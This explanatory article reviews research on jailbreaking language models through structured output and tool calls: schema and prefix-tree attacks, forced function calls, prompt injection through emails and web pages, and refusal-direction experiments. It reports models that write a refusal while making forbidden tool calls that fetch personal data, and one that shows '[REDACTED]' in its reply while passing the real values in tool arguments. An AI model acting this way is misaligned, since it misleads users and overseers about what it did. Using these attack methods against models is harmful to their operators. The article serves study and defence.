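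*BreakFun* (Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas, 2025) put a harmless-looking Python class in the prompt and asked models what the code would print. This produced harmful answers to an average of 89% of requests across 13 models. The class served as a schema but wasn't enforced during decoding, so it could make refusals less likely but couldn't block them.

### The probabilities in Phi-3.5-MoE

To see how a schema weakens a model's resistance, Zhang and colleagues examined the token probabilities of Phi-3.5-MoE, an open model from Microsoft. They sorted its likely continuations into refusals, safe text and harmful text, and added the elements of the attack one after another:

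1. With a direct request, the model refused with a probability of nearly 100%.
2. An affirmative opening made little difference.
3. Requiring JSON format cut the probability of a refusal by about half.
4. With the fixed-value attack, direct refusals disappeared, but safe text remained very likely.
5. Adding a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, made harmful text the most likely outcome.
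6. When the schema also included harmful text that a weaker model had written, all five of the most likely continuations were harmful.

The third step is the most informative about ordinary structured output, since the JSON requirement contained no harmful text. A JSON string can hold a refusal, so the format probably made refusal less likely because the model had learned to refuse mainly in ordinary replies. The fourth step separates preventing the usual refusal from producing harmful output, which a success rate combines. The schema had removed that refusal, but the model would still often have filled the remaining field with something harmless. Further pressure was needed to make harmful output the most likely result.

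This case study covers one model, and the size of each step could easily differ in others. GPT-4o, for instance, complied with every AdvBench request under the fixed-value attack, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't observe its token probabilities in the same way.

### Shallow safety training and its limits

Zhang and colleagues relate their result to the 2024 finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply, which a schema can dictate. Wang, Chen and colleagues later found, in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Output Prefix Jailbreaks*, that even a simple, readable snippet is an effective attack when it comes at the beginning of the output.

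Attackers can append a jailbreak suffix to a request. A search program finds these strings by trying to make the model start its reply with an affirmation. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) analysed more than 1,000 of them for Gemma 2. Even when the affirmation was already prefilled, many of them made attacks more successful than a meaningless suffix did, so they must also affect the model in some other way.

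The second step of the Phi case study also suggests that both the content and the position of the forced text matter, since an affirmative opening alone barely weakened the refusal.

### The dispute over the prefix-tree attack

*Exploiting Prefix-Tree in Structured Output Interfaces for Enhancing Jailbreak Attacking* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, February 2025) describes an earlier attack that uses the format to forbid refusals but doesn't put the harmful request in the schema. The attacker starts with a pattern that rules out certain opening phrases. If the model refuses with different wording, the attacker bans that too and tries again. If a classifier finds the text harmful, the attacker lets the model continue from it. The attempts form a tree, and the attacker keeps the path that the classifier rates most harmful.

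Li and colleagues tested five older open models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen families. The average attack success rate was 96% and 98% on two benchmarks and 72% on HarmBench. This was 2 to 3 percentage points better than JailMine, an existing method that changes the model's logits directly, and they describe the improvement as limited.

They also tried the attack on two small reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. It succeeded every time when they constrained the reasoning, but only 35% to 44% of the time when they constrained just the final answer. Banning the usual openings of an answer is evidently less effective once the model has reasoned towards a refusal.

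Zhang and colleagues call the attack non-functional in practice. The bans rely on negative lookahead, a feature of regular expressions (patterns that describe strings) that excludes text starting with a given phrase. According to Zhang and colleagues, the attack's claimed grammar engines, XGrammar and Outlines, don't support that feature. In June 2026, however, Zhang, Lu and Li used the same attack as a comparison for their own and reported results for all ten of their models:

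| | ASR, plain request | ASR, prefix-tree attack | Malicious rate, plain request | Malicious rate, prefix-tree attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five local models | 54.9% | 30.0% | 36.6% | 7.7% |
| Five API models | 22.0% | 27.7% | 11.0% | 15.3% |

On the local models, the attack had a lower ASR than plain requests in eight of ten comparisons. Zhang, Lu and Li suggest that general-purpose jailbreaks reduce the quality of the code. The models and tasks also differ from those of Li and colleagues, so the low rates don't contradict the earlier ones.

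The objection about XGrammar does not apply to Li and colleagues' work, because they name only Outlines, running under vLLM, as their grammar engine. vLLM's newer V1 engine gained support for regular expressions through XGrammar on 11 March 2025, after their paper, with a change by Bryant (2025), *[V1] Add regex structured output support with xgrammar*. The objection's technical claim does fit XGrammar's documentation, since the features listed in XGrammar's *Lark Grammar* include groups and repetition but not lookahead.

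The case of Outlines is harder to settle. The current code in vLLM's *backend outlines* checks for features that its regular-expression library doesn't support, probably including lookahead, but the version that Li and colleagues used in early 2025 may have been different. Zhang, Lu and Li name llguidance as the engine for their own attack but don't name the one on which they ran the prefix-tree attack.

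An engine without lookahead can still enforce a ban on replies that start with "Ahoy", though the pattern is longer. A standard result in formal language theory is that if a regular expression can describe a set of strings, another can describe every string outside it. The attack is therefore possible in principle, but it is unclear whether Li and colleagues' exact set-up worked as printed. They report that with more than 30 banned openings, building the pattern became intolerably slow and could make the service time out.

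### Disclosure and untested models

Zhang and colleagues disclosed the schema attacks to OpenAI and Google in early 2025, and the embargo has since ended. They also notified the maintainers of XGrammar, who acknowledged the problem. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI and Google have changed, and the project page warns against assuming that any particular API has a fix. The published success rates apply to the model versions tested, such as the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, and current services may behave differently.

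The public code contains only sanitized demonstrations, but verified academic researchers can get the full test software. The ACM, the computing society that runs the conference, gave the paper a "Results Reproduced" badge, which provides some assurance that its figures don't depend on an error in the original runs.

Zhang and colleagues did not test preview models, which they considered unstable, or any of Anthropic's models. They explain that their attack didn't apply to Anthropic's public API because the API had no constrained decoding based on JSON Schema. Anthropic's API now enforces schemas during generation, so that reason no longer holds. The paper doesn't show whether Claude resists schema attacks.

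Neither the paper nor the project page documents any real misuse. Requests to a commercial API are private, so a successful attack by a client might leave no public trace, and the lack of known cases is weak evidence that attempts are rare.

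## Why models make harmful tool calls that they would refuse in text

A tool call can carry harmful text in one of its arguments, or it can make a program do something harmful. The phone shop's assistant might refuse to write an insult in a chat but put one in the `message` argument of an email function. It might also tell a stranger that it can't share a customer's address while calling the function that looks it up. The model writes these arguments itself, unlike in the schema attacks of the previous section, where a fixed value dictated the output.

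### Forced calls in 2024

*The Dark Side of Function Calling* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, July 2024) showed that models that refused to write harmful content in chat would write it in a tool argument. Wu and colleagues defined a function whose description called for the content, made its argument mandatory and forced the model to call it. An earlier team had tried three functions on GPT-4 without success. Wu and colleagues say it failed because it looked for harmful content in the model's final reply, not in the argument.

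Wu and colleagues sent 50 requests from AdvBench to six models and had GPT-4 judge the function-call arguments. When a request failed, they retried up to four times, asking for a different type of text, such as a manual instead of a tutorial. They also tested three of the models with the function definition pasted into an ordinary chat message, and again with the function kept but the model free to choose whether to call it.

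| Model | Forced call, one try | Forced call, up to five tries | Same text in chat | Automatic choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 98% | 12% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90% | 98% | 0% | 34% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 86% | 4% | 32% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 preview) | 88% | 100% | – | – |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 96% | 100% | – | – |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 98% | 100% | – | – |

The published average success rate is over 90%, where a request is a success if any of the five tries worked. The average for a single try is 85%.

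The causes appear to differ between models. GPT-4o complied with one request in 50 when it could decline the call, so the forced call accounts for nearly all of its failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote harmful tool-call arguments for about a third of the requests even when they could decline, although they almost never complied in chat. The tool format alone weakened refusal in these two models, and forcing the call eliminated most of the remaining refusals.

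Forcing a tool call, like masking tokens, prevents the model from refusing where it usually would. The models could still have refused inside the string argument, but they rarely did unless prompted to.

Wu and colleagues name missing filters as a lesser cause. Gemini's safety filter stopped 34% and 30% of the requests in two other attacks but none in this one. GPT-4o could also be led to repeat the harmful text from the function's argument in its final reply, after the function returned, for 96% of the requests.

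All six models are now old, and 50 requests is a small sample. Research in 2026 has mostly left the model free to answer in text, so it tests the effect of the tool format better than the effect of forced calls.

### Refusing and calling in the same run

Suppose someone claiming to be a customer's brother asks the phone shop's assistant for her address. He sees only a reply saying that the assistant can't share personal details, but the server log shows that it also called `get_address`.

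In February 2026, Cartagena and Teixeira counted such cases in *Mind the GAP*. They gave six models mock tools in six regulated fields, including finance, law and medicine, and collected 17,420 usable runs. Most runs contained a request for protected data, often wrapped in a known jailbreak technique, and 3,887 contained a legitimate request. They labelled calls as forbidden using rules written in code, not a language-model judge. The rules wrongly flagged 3.8% of the legitimate runs overall and 14.2% of DeepSeek V3.2's.

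Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a forbidden call alongside 1.0% of its written refusals under a system prompt that stressed safety, while GPT-5.2 did so alongside 79.3% (211 of 266) under one that encouraged tool use. Even with the safety prompt, the six models refused in writing but still made a forbidden call in 219 runs, or about 5% of the harmful requests sent with that prompt.

Under a neutral system prompt, GPT-5.2 refused but also made a forbidden call in 21% of runs. More often, in another 46% of runs, it made the call without refusing and included planted personal data in its reply.

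Cartagena and Teixeira looked for the refusal in the last message, after all the calls had finished. A model may therefore have fetched the data, identified it as sensitive and then declined to pass it on. They consider this explanation hard to reconcile with the 167 of the 219 runs that had exactly one forbidden call, but a model that fetched the data once and then refused to share it would also make exactly one forbidden call. In a real system, the query would have reached the database either way.

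In *Before Retrieval Begins* (October 2026), Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy largely avoid this ambiguity by looking for the refusal in the same turn as the call. They gave seven open models (3 to 12 billion parameters) a single tool, which fetches a web page, and 296 harmful requests, each with a relevant web address. The models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of the calls they made on these requests. The share ranged from none for Mistral-7B to 46.6% for Mistral-Nemo-12B. Since the tool had not yet returned anything, the refusal is unlikely to be a reaction to the page.

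The reasoning that some models write before acting gives some clues about how this happens. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the request as a jailbreak and resolved not to help. It then tried to read four production credentials, reasoning that the access controls would stop it if the user lacked permission. A rule did block the calls. A keyword classifier put 222 of Claude's 254 examined failures in the same broad group, in which the model acknowledges a risk and then acts, but Cartagena and Teixeira treat these labels as exploratory. GPT-5.2 sometimes replaced personal data with "[REDACTED]" in its reply while passing the real values in the tool arguments.

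### Why a low call rate can mislead

A model that rarely uses tools makes few forbidden calls, even if its judgement is poor. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models, but it made no calls at all in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

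The same effect explains an odd result for DeepSeek V3.2. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, the share of its runs without forbidden calls rose from 21% to 50% because the model made fewer calls. Cartagena and Teixeira couldn't identify why it made fewer.

A model can also give a harmful answer without calling the tool. In Nawal and colleagues' test, Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of the harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models. For another 59.5%, it gave a harmful answer without fetching it. In total, it answered 67.2% of the requests harmfully, but a test that scored only the answers given after a call would have made it look like the safest model.

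### The same request in chat and with tools

A different kind of gap appears when a model refuses a request in one run and acts on it in another. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured this in October with 2,304 prompts on finance, healthcare, education and law. The prompts form groups of three: a request in plain chat, a version with tools available, and a version with tools and added pressure, such as a claim of special authority. Half of the groups are harmful and half benign. If *R* is the set of harmful requests that a model refused in chat, the gap in tool mode *m* is

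$$\Delta_m = \frac{|\{t \in R : \text{the model makes an unsafe call for } t \text{ in mode } m\}|}{|R|}$$

Dividing by the number of chat refusals keeps a model from getting a large gap merely because it seldom refuses anything.

| Model | Refused in chat | Gap with tools | Gap with tools and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 65.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 34.7% |
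| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Command R7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

Qwen3-14B refused 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat, but when it had tools, it made an unsafe call for about 150 of those 289. The highest figure, 66%, applies only to this model under pressure. Pressure made little difference to the other models, so ordinary tool use accounts for most of the gap between chat and tool calls. Command R7B has the smallest gap, but it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

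The prompts with tools also mention the tools, so the wording changes along with the set-up. Rewording a request might sometimes get past a refusal in chat too, and Gupta and colleagues have no control that measures how often. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* reports that reframing requests as tool operations also lowered refusals across 1,040 matched pairs of prompts. The refusal rate fell from 85.2% to 45.0% for GPT-OSS-20b, from 76.9% to 46.3% for DeepSeek-Chat and from 80.7% to 69.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

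Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated the effect of the tool from that of the instructions. In September, they took requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for models with tools, and left the user's words unchanged. They varied only the surrounding set-up:

| Model | Refusal in plain chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools visible, answer in prose | Tools visible, make the call |
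|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

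Telling the models that they were agents had little effect. Showing them the tools lowered refusal in all eight, even though the prompt told them to answer in prose. This step accounts for 23% to 62% of the total drop, and for 35% to 88% in another version where the system prompt still contained an instruction to make calls.

In plain chat, Rodríguez and colleagues used a language-model judge to identify refusals. When tools were visible, they checked for compliance by searching the output for a call to the harmful function. The drop in the fourth column therefore appears to consist of calls that the models made despite an explicit instruction to answer in prose. The difference in scoring may explain some of the drop between chat and tools, but it can't explain the further drop in the last column.

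The wording of a request also affects whether a model makes the tool call. Nawal and colleagues split 147 of their harmful requests into a topic, an operation and a detail about how specific the answer should be. In "write insults for customers, word for word", the topic is insults, the operation is writing and the detail is "word for word". Replacing the operation with a neutral phrase raised the rate of calls by 19 points on average, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the detail. The effect of replacing the operation ranged from a fall of 6 points in Mistral-7B to a rise of 40 in Llama-3.2-3B. It was also the replacement with the largest effect in the three closed models they tested, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

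This fits the earlier finding in *Mood Matters* that models refuse partly because a request is phrased as a command. However, removing the harmful operation from a request usually makes it less harmful, so some of the additional calls may have been reasonable.

### Estimating a refusal direction

At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. The refusal direction that Epifantsev and colleagues used on multiple-choice questions is a pattern in these numbers.

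To estimate one for each of their models, Gupta and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token before the reply, for harmful and benign chat prompts. They averaged each group, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1. With *μ* for the averages and *x* for the activations on a new prompt, the direction *r* and the strength of the signal *a* are

$$r = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}}{\|\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}\|} \qquad a(x) = r \cdot x$$

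If a model had only two activations, with averages of (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, −1) for benign ones, the difference would be (4, 3), which has length 5, so *r* would be (0.8, 0.6). A harmful chat prompt with activations (5, 2) would have a signal of 5.2. If the version with tools had activations (3, 1), its signal would be only 3.0.

The usual name, "refusal direction", is slightly inaccurate, because the direction is calculated by comparing harmful prompts with benign ones, not refusals with answers. Gupta and colleagues therefore estimated a second direction by comparing harmful requests that the model had refused with harmful requests that it had answered. The two directions were similar but not identical, with cosine similarities from 0.69 to 0.86 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones).

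In four of the five models, the signal was weaker on average when tools were present, while Llama-3.1-70B showed no clear change. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. When one run contained an unsafe call and another did not, the unsafe run had the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

### Restoring the signal

If the weaker signal causes the unsafe calls, raising it to its level in chat should prevent them. Gupta and colleagues tried this by changing the activations during the run with tools:

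$$x' = x + \bigl(a(x_{\text{chat}}) - a(x)\bigr)\, r$$

In the two-number example, this adds 2.2 times *r* to (3, 1), giving (4.76, 2.32), which brings the signal back to 5.2. The part at right angles to *r* stays the same. The researchers made this change at one layer for 300 harmful prompts per model and counted how many of the unsafe calls disappeared.

| Model | Prompts with an unsafe call | Unsafe calls reversed | Replaced by a safe call | Replaced by no call |
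|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 61% | 13% | 3% | 9% |
| Mistral-7B | 32% | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Command R7B | 12% | 34% | 6% | 29% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13% | 90% | 3% | 87% |

In four of the models, at least two thirds of the unsafe calls still occurred. In most of the reversals, the model made no call at all, and 80% to 96% of the remaining calls were unsafe. So the signal somewhat affects whether a model makes a call, but it does little to make the call safer.

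In Qwen3-14B, adding the direction at the strongest setting that still gave coherent output cut unsafe calls from 54% to 24% of harmful prompts, but it also cut tool use on benign prompts from 66% to 48%.

The effect was limited, possibly because refusal depends on several directions, layers or token positions, while the intervention restores a single number at a single layer. In Llama-3.1-70B, there was little to restore because the signal hadn't clearly fallen.

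The chosen refusal direction may also be a poor one. Removing a good one should lower refusals and barely change the model's predictions on harmless prompts. Gupta and colleagues used an established limit for the second condition, a KL divergence below 0.1 between predictions before and after the removal. Only Command R7B met it, with 0.04, while Gemma-3-27B reached 11.34. Removing the direction raised refusals in Qwen3-14B from 78% to 94%. A version adjusted to keep Gemma's output coherent raised its refusals from 66% to 100%. Gemma's 90% in the table, which is based on only about 39 unsafe calls, is therefore weak evidence that a missing refusal signal caused them.

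### A weaker signal or a higher threshold

Rodríguez and colleagues calculated a direction from harmful and benign requests in almost the same way, but called it a harm direction. They concluded that models still recognise harm when tools are present. When the same model had tools, a direction estimated from chat ranked a harmful request above a benign one in 76% to 91% of pairs.

They also found that the activations shifted along this direction when tools appeared, but no more than along randomly chosen directions. The fall that Gupta and colleagues measured may therefore be part of a general change in the activations, with no special connection to refusal. Gupta and colleagues compared their direction with a random one only for the effect of removing it.

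According to Rodríguez and colleagues, the larger change is in how strong the harm signal must be before the model refuses. The models usually refused even requests with a fairly weak signal in chat, but with tools they mostly refused only those with a strong one. Among the third of requests with the weakest signals, the refusal rate was 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat.

A higher threshold could also explain why restoring the signal did so little. If a model needs a stronger signal to refuse with tools than in chat, returning the signal to its chat level will leave many requests below the threshold. Llama-3.1-70B, the only model in both studies, fits this explanation because it made unsafe calls without a clear fall in the signal. Neither team tested this explanation directly, so it remains a conjecture.

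Rodríguez and colleagues also found some differences inside the models. In seven of them, disabling the neurons that contributed most to the harm signal in one mode weakened the signal in that mode more than disabling the other mode's neurons did. GPT-OSS-20b, which sends each token through only some of its components, was harder to analyze this way.

Refusals with tools were also easier to break. Rodríguez and colleagues ran an automated search for jailbreak suffixes on requests that a model had refused both with tools and in chat. Within 40 steps, the search broke all of Llama-3.1-70B's refusals with tools and 20% of Gemma-4-12B's, but none of either model's refusals in chat.

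### How far text refusal carries over

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models choose words and tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training has mainly shaped the words. Results from inside the models give this some support. Any separation is only partial, though, because text can change tool use considerably. The safety prompt raised GPT-5.2's share of runs without a forbidden call from 31% to 73%, and it helped all the other models too.

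Nawal and colleagues tested the connection by training their seven models on 80 harmful requests answered with prose refusals and 80 benign requests answered normally. The training data contained no tool calls. In three models, the rate of calls on new harmful requests fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while the models still fetched the page for about 95% or more of the benign requests. Training on prose refusals had also helped with code in two of the three models that Zhang, Lu and Li tested.

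Training damaged the other four models to varying degrees. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped fetching pages even for benign requests, Qwen2.5-7B produced repeated fragments of tool calls, and Llama-3.2-3B stopped making about a fifth of its benign calls. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, with the same settings, so gentler settings might have worked better.

Strengthening a direction for text refusal also had mixed effects, reducing tool calls on harmful requests by 71 points in Mistral-Nemo-12B but increasing them by 12 points in Qwen2.5-7B. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests in text will also withhold the tool call.

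### Instructions hidden in other people's text

In all of these tests, the user asks for the harmful action, whereas in a prompt injection the instruction comes from a third party, such as someone who wrote a web page or an email.

Suppose the phone shop's assistant reads incoming emails and can call a function named `send_voucher`. A customer writes to complain about a cracked screen and adds a line telling the assistant to send him a voucher. The owner asked only for a summary of the email. If the assistant follows the added line, constrained decoding won't block the call, because the call is valid.

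The attack is possible because the model receives everything as one text. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) explains that software for agents appends each tool result to the prompt, and the model bases its next decision on that prompt. Labels can mark the email as data, but the model has to learn to respect them because nothing in the generation process enforces them.

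Refusal training is poorly suited to preventing prompt injection. Sending a voucher is harmless, and the assistant should do it when the owner asks. To resist an injected request for one, the model has to identify who gave the instruction, and detecting harmful content may not help it do that.

Researchers have built separate benchmarks, including InjecAgent and AgentDojo, for attacks that place instructions in tool results. The success rates given earlier in this section don't measure how often those attacks succeed. Gupta and colleagues, for example, recorded only the calls that models proposed and never returned a result that could have contained an instruction.

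In Nawal and colleagues' experiment, the models fetched the page 95% to 100% of the time when the user asked for a summary. This is what they should do, but it means that an attacker who controls a page can expect the model to read it. After the models had fetched a page for a harmful request, an average of 74.5% of their answers were harmful. The pages contained material that supported the request, which may have contributed. However, this wasn't injection, because the user wanted the harmful answer.

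An API client can also submit a misleading history of earlier tool calls. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Prompt* that this can raise the rate of harmful output.

### Harmful arguments and executed calls

Harmful text in a tool call's arguments does damage if someone reads or publishes it. Wu and colleagues measured this kind of text. Liu and colleagues also limit their claims to it, and point out that an unauthorised action would also require the right permissions and a way past the application's own checks.

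Some of the unsafe calls in the simulations would probably have failed against a real database. In one of Gupta and colleagues' published examples, Gemma-3-27B refuses to fetch a patient's record without a patient number, then requests the record of patient "12345", a number it made up. In another, Llama-3.1-70B enters "client_id" as the client number. Cartagena and Teixeira's mock tools required no login and returned all their data regardless of the request. Code execution through tool arguments is a separate danger that depends on flaws in the receiving software.

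Yu and colleagues came closer to measuring consequences by simulating a bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting larger sums. The requests contained no jailbreaks. In one example, a user asked for a $2,000 transfer and called it an internal correction. Without tools, the model replied that the sum was over the limit, but with tools, it made two $1,000 transfers when the bank allowed violations and tried to send the full sum when the bank blocked them.

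For requests that involved some arithmetic, Llama-3.1-70B attempted a violation in 82% of cases in the bank that blocked violations and completed one in 41% of cases in the bank that allowed them. These figures come from separate runs, so they can't be used to calculate how many attempts failed, but they show that the rate of harm depends heavily on whether a researcher counts attempts or completed transfers. Yu and colleagues tested only two open models. Llama-3.1-70B also broke the rules in 63% of baseline cases, so a general weakness at following limits may explain part of the result.

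There is little evidence about the most capable models. The measurements of activations come entirely from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and Rodríguez and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes where they could. The results for closed models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are only behavioural. Gupta and colleagues used the newer Claude Opus 5 to label refusals but didn't test its own tool calls.

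Simulations can also understate the danger. Cartagena and Teixeira judged each call separately, so they would have missed a model that combined two permitted lookups to infer confidential information. They cite an attack that combined individually harmless calls into harmful sequences and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

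## How output becomes malformed

The tool calls in the previous section did harm because the program could parse them. Malformed output, which a program can't parse or which doesn't satisfy the schema, normally causes an error when the program checks it. That error serves as a warning to the developer, but several common ways of handling malformed output remove it.

### Replies without enforcement

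A phone shop that asks for JSON only in its prompt might get `Sure! {"price": "£299"}` instead of `{"price": 299}`. The parser fails on `Sure!`, and even if the shop removes it, the price is still a string instead of a number.

*RL-Struct* (Hu and Wu, 2025) counted such faults on one task, writing recipes as JSON. Without enforcement, 82.1% of GPT-3.5's replies and 83.5% of Mistral-7B's were valid JSON. Three small models with extra training on example answers ranged from 72.1% to 85.4%. Many of the valid replies had the wrong fields. GPT-3.5 supplied only 55.2% of the required ones and invented 15.2% of the fields it wrote. One of the small models, Qwen3-4B, reached 100% valid JSON when Hu and Wu added the grammar engine Outlines.

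These models are small or old. There seems to be no comparable published rate for the current flagship models without enforcement.

### Truncation and refusal

Suppose the phone shop uses a model to turn complaint emails into refund records. One record should read `{"order": "A17", "refund": 1250, "needs_review": true}`, but the reply reaches its token limit after `{"order": "A17", "refund": 125`. The cut can fall inside a number because models often write a long number as several tokens. Constrained decoding can't prevent this truncation, because the mask controls which token comes next, not how many tokens the server generates.

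How often output is truncated depends heavily on the model and the token limit. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave several models 100 hard competition math problems and a prompt with a long schema that asked for the reasoning as well as the answer. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 ran out of room on 49% of the problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 5% and GPT-4o-mini on none. Haiku's rate fell to 9% with a limit of 4,096 tokens and to 2% with 8,192.

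A refusal can also replace the record. If an email contains abuse, the shop may get back "I can't help with this message" instead of an order number. An enforced grammar would normally block those words, so this failure occurs only where the provider lets refusals bypass the mask. Anthropic gives the refusal message precedence over the schema, so parsing fails even though the safety measure has worked.

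Harmless schemas can trigger refusals too. According to Anthropic, a field for the model's step-by-step reasoning may lead to a `reasoning_extraction` refusal. Anthropic recommends requesting a short explanation instead.

### Schema features that the engine doesn't enforce

OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs return an error when a strict schema uses an unsupported feature, so the developer finds out before the model writes anything. An unsupported feature is harder to notice when an engine accepts the schema but enforces only part of it. If the shop's schema limits a list to three phones and the engine ignores that limit, the model can return four. Geng and colleagues found that open engines didn't always produce compliant output for the schemas they accepted, although Outlines failed mainly because it timed out.

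Client libraries add another step. Anthropic's Python library transforms the developer's schema before sending it and validates the reply afterwards. A reply can therefore satisfy the schema the API received but fail the library's check.

Anthropic also documents a fault in a supported feature. Claude may return an `enum` value with different capitalization, typically in the first letter of a word after a space. If the shop allows `"Full refund"` and `"Store credit"`, it may receive `"Store Credit"`. The API gives no error or special status. A program that compares the strings exactly will match neither option and run whatever code it has for unknown values.

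### Damaged tool calls

A model generates a tool call as text, like any other output. The serving software uses markers to find where the call begins and ends, then extracts the function name and arguments from between them. If the model leaves out a marker or writes the call in the wrong notation, the extraction fails. For a weather call, the application might then receive `get_weather London` as ordinary text, or only an error status.

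Google uses the status `MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL` for a function call that is syntactically invalid and can't be parsed. Google's *FirebaseAILogic Framework Reference* lists a separate status for a call the model makes when the request enabled no tools.

*MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL finish reason happens too frequently with vertex AI*, a post on Google's developer forum, gives a rough example of how a prompt can cause malformed function calls. The developer's system prompt insisted that the model call a weather tool, and about one request in ten ended in a malformed call on one of Google's two APIs, with a higher rate on the other. This is one person's informal count, and he made the prompt perverse on purpose. He also complained that Google withholds the malformed call, whereas other providers return it as a regular response, which lets the developer see what the model wrote.

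Truncation can also leave an incomplete tool call at the end of a reply from Anthropic's API, and the application then has to request the call again with a higher token limit. A schema for the final answer doesn't prevent this, because Anthropic's grammar for JSON replies doesn't apply to tool calls.

### Status fields to check before parsing

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all report why generation stopped. OpenAI's two current APIs, Chat Completions and Responses, use different fields for this. The table draws on OpenAI's documentation, Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* and Google's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)*.

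| Event | OpenAI, Chat Completions | OpenAI, Responses | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit | `finish_reason: length` | `status: incomplete`, reason `max_output_tokens` | `stop_reason: max_tokens` or `model_context_window_exceeded` | `MAX_TOKENS` |
| Refusal | Text in `message.refusal` | Content of type `refusal` | `stop_reason: refusal` | Mostly reported as filtering |
| Filter stops the output | `finish_reason: content_filter` | `status: incomplete`, reason `content_filter` | `stop_reason: refusal` | `SAFETY`, `BLOCKLIST`, `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` and others |
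| Normal end | `finish_reason: stop` | `status: completed` | `end_turn`, or `tool_use` for a call | `STOP` |

An ordinary error handler will miss most of these events. Anthropic, for example, returns a refusal with HTTP code 200, which normally means success. A careful program makes five checks before it parses anything:

1. The request went through without a network or server error.
2. The reply has content. When a prompt is at fault, Google returns no candidate replies and puts the reason in a field called `promptFeedback`. Claude sometimes returns an empty reply marked `end_turn`, typically after a tool result.
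3. The status is one that the program recognizes as a normal end. Checking only for known failures is riskier, because Anthropic also has `pause_turn`, which means that a tool running on its servers has reached its iteration limit and the reply is unfinished.
4. The reply contains no refusal. OpenAI's sample code for Chat Completions checks the `refusal` field separately from `finish_reason`.
5. The reply is of the expected kind, a tool call or text.

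After parsing, the program still has to validate the object against the schema. With Anthropic's API, it should ignore capitalization when comparing `enum` values.

A response can have a normal status and still contain an incomplete object. Developers can set stop sequences, which are strings that end generation when the model writes them. If the shop uses `###` as a stop sequence and a customer's email contains those characters, generation ends when the model copies them into the record, leaving it incomplete. Anthropic reports this as `stop_sequence`, but OpenAI's `stop` and Google's `STOP` cover both a natural end and a stop sequence.

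Streaming, in which the API sends the reply piece by piece, makes the checks harder. Anthropic sends the stop reason only in a `message_delta` event, after the message has started. OpenAI promotes streaming as a way to handle tool arguments as soon as they are available. But a program that acts on the first fields of a refund record may pay the customer before it detects that the reply is incomplete.

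### Causing these failures on purpose

Anyone whose text reaches the model can try to trigger the same failures. The simplest method is to ask the model to abandon the required format. For example, a customer might end a review by asking for the summary as a limerick. If the shop only asked for JSON in its prompt, the model may reply with just the limerick, and parsing fails. If the API enforces a schema, the limerick can appear only inside a string field, so the object is valid but the summary is useless. If the model can choose whether to call a tool, the customer's text may persuade it to answer in prose, and the program never receives the call. Forcing the call prevents this, but it also removes the option of a prose reply, which is where models usually refuse.

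Lengthening the output can make it malformed even when the API enforces the schema. If the shop asks for a list of every phone mentioned in an email, a customer can make the list very long by pasting in a catalogue. OpenAI's version of JSON Schema lets the developer limit the length of a list. Anthropic's version has no maximum length setting for lists or strings, so the developer must limit the input or rely on instructions to the model.

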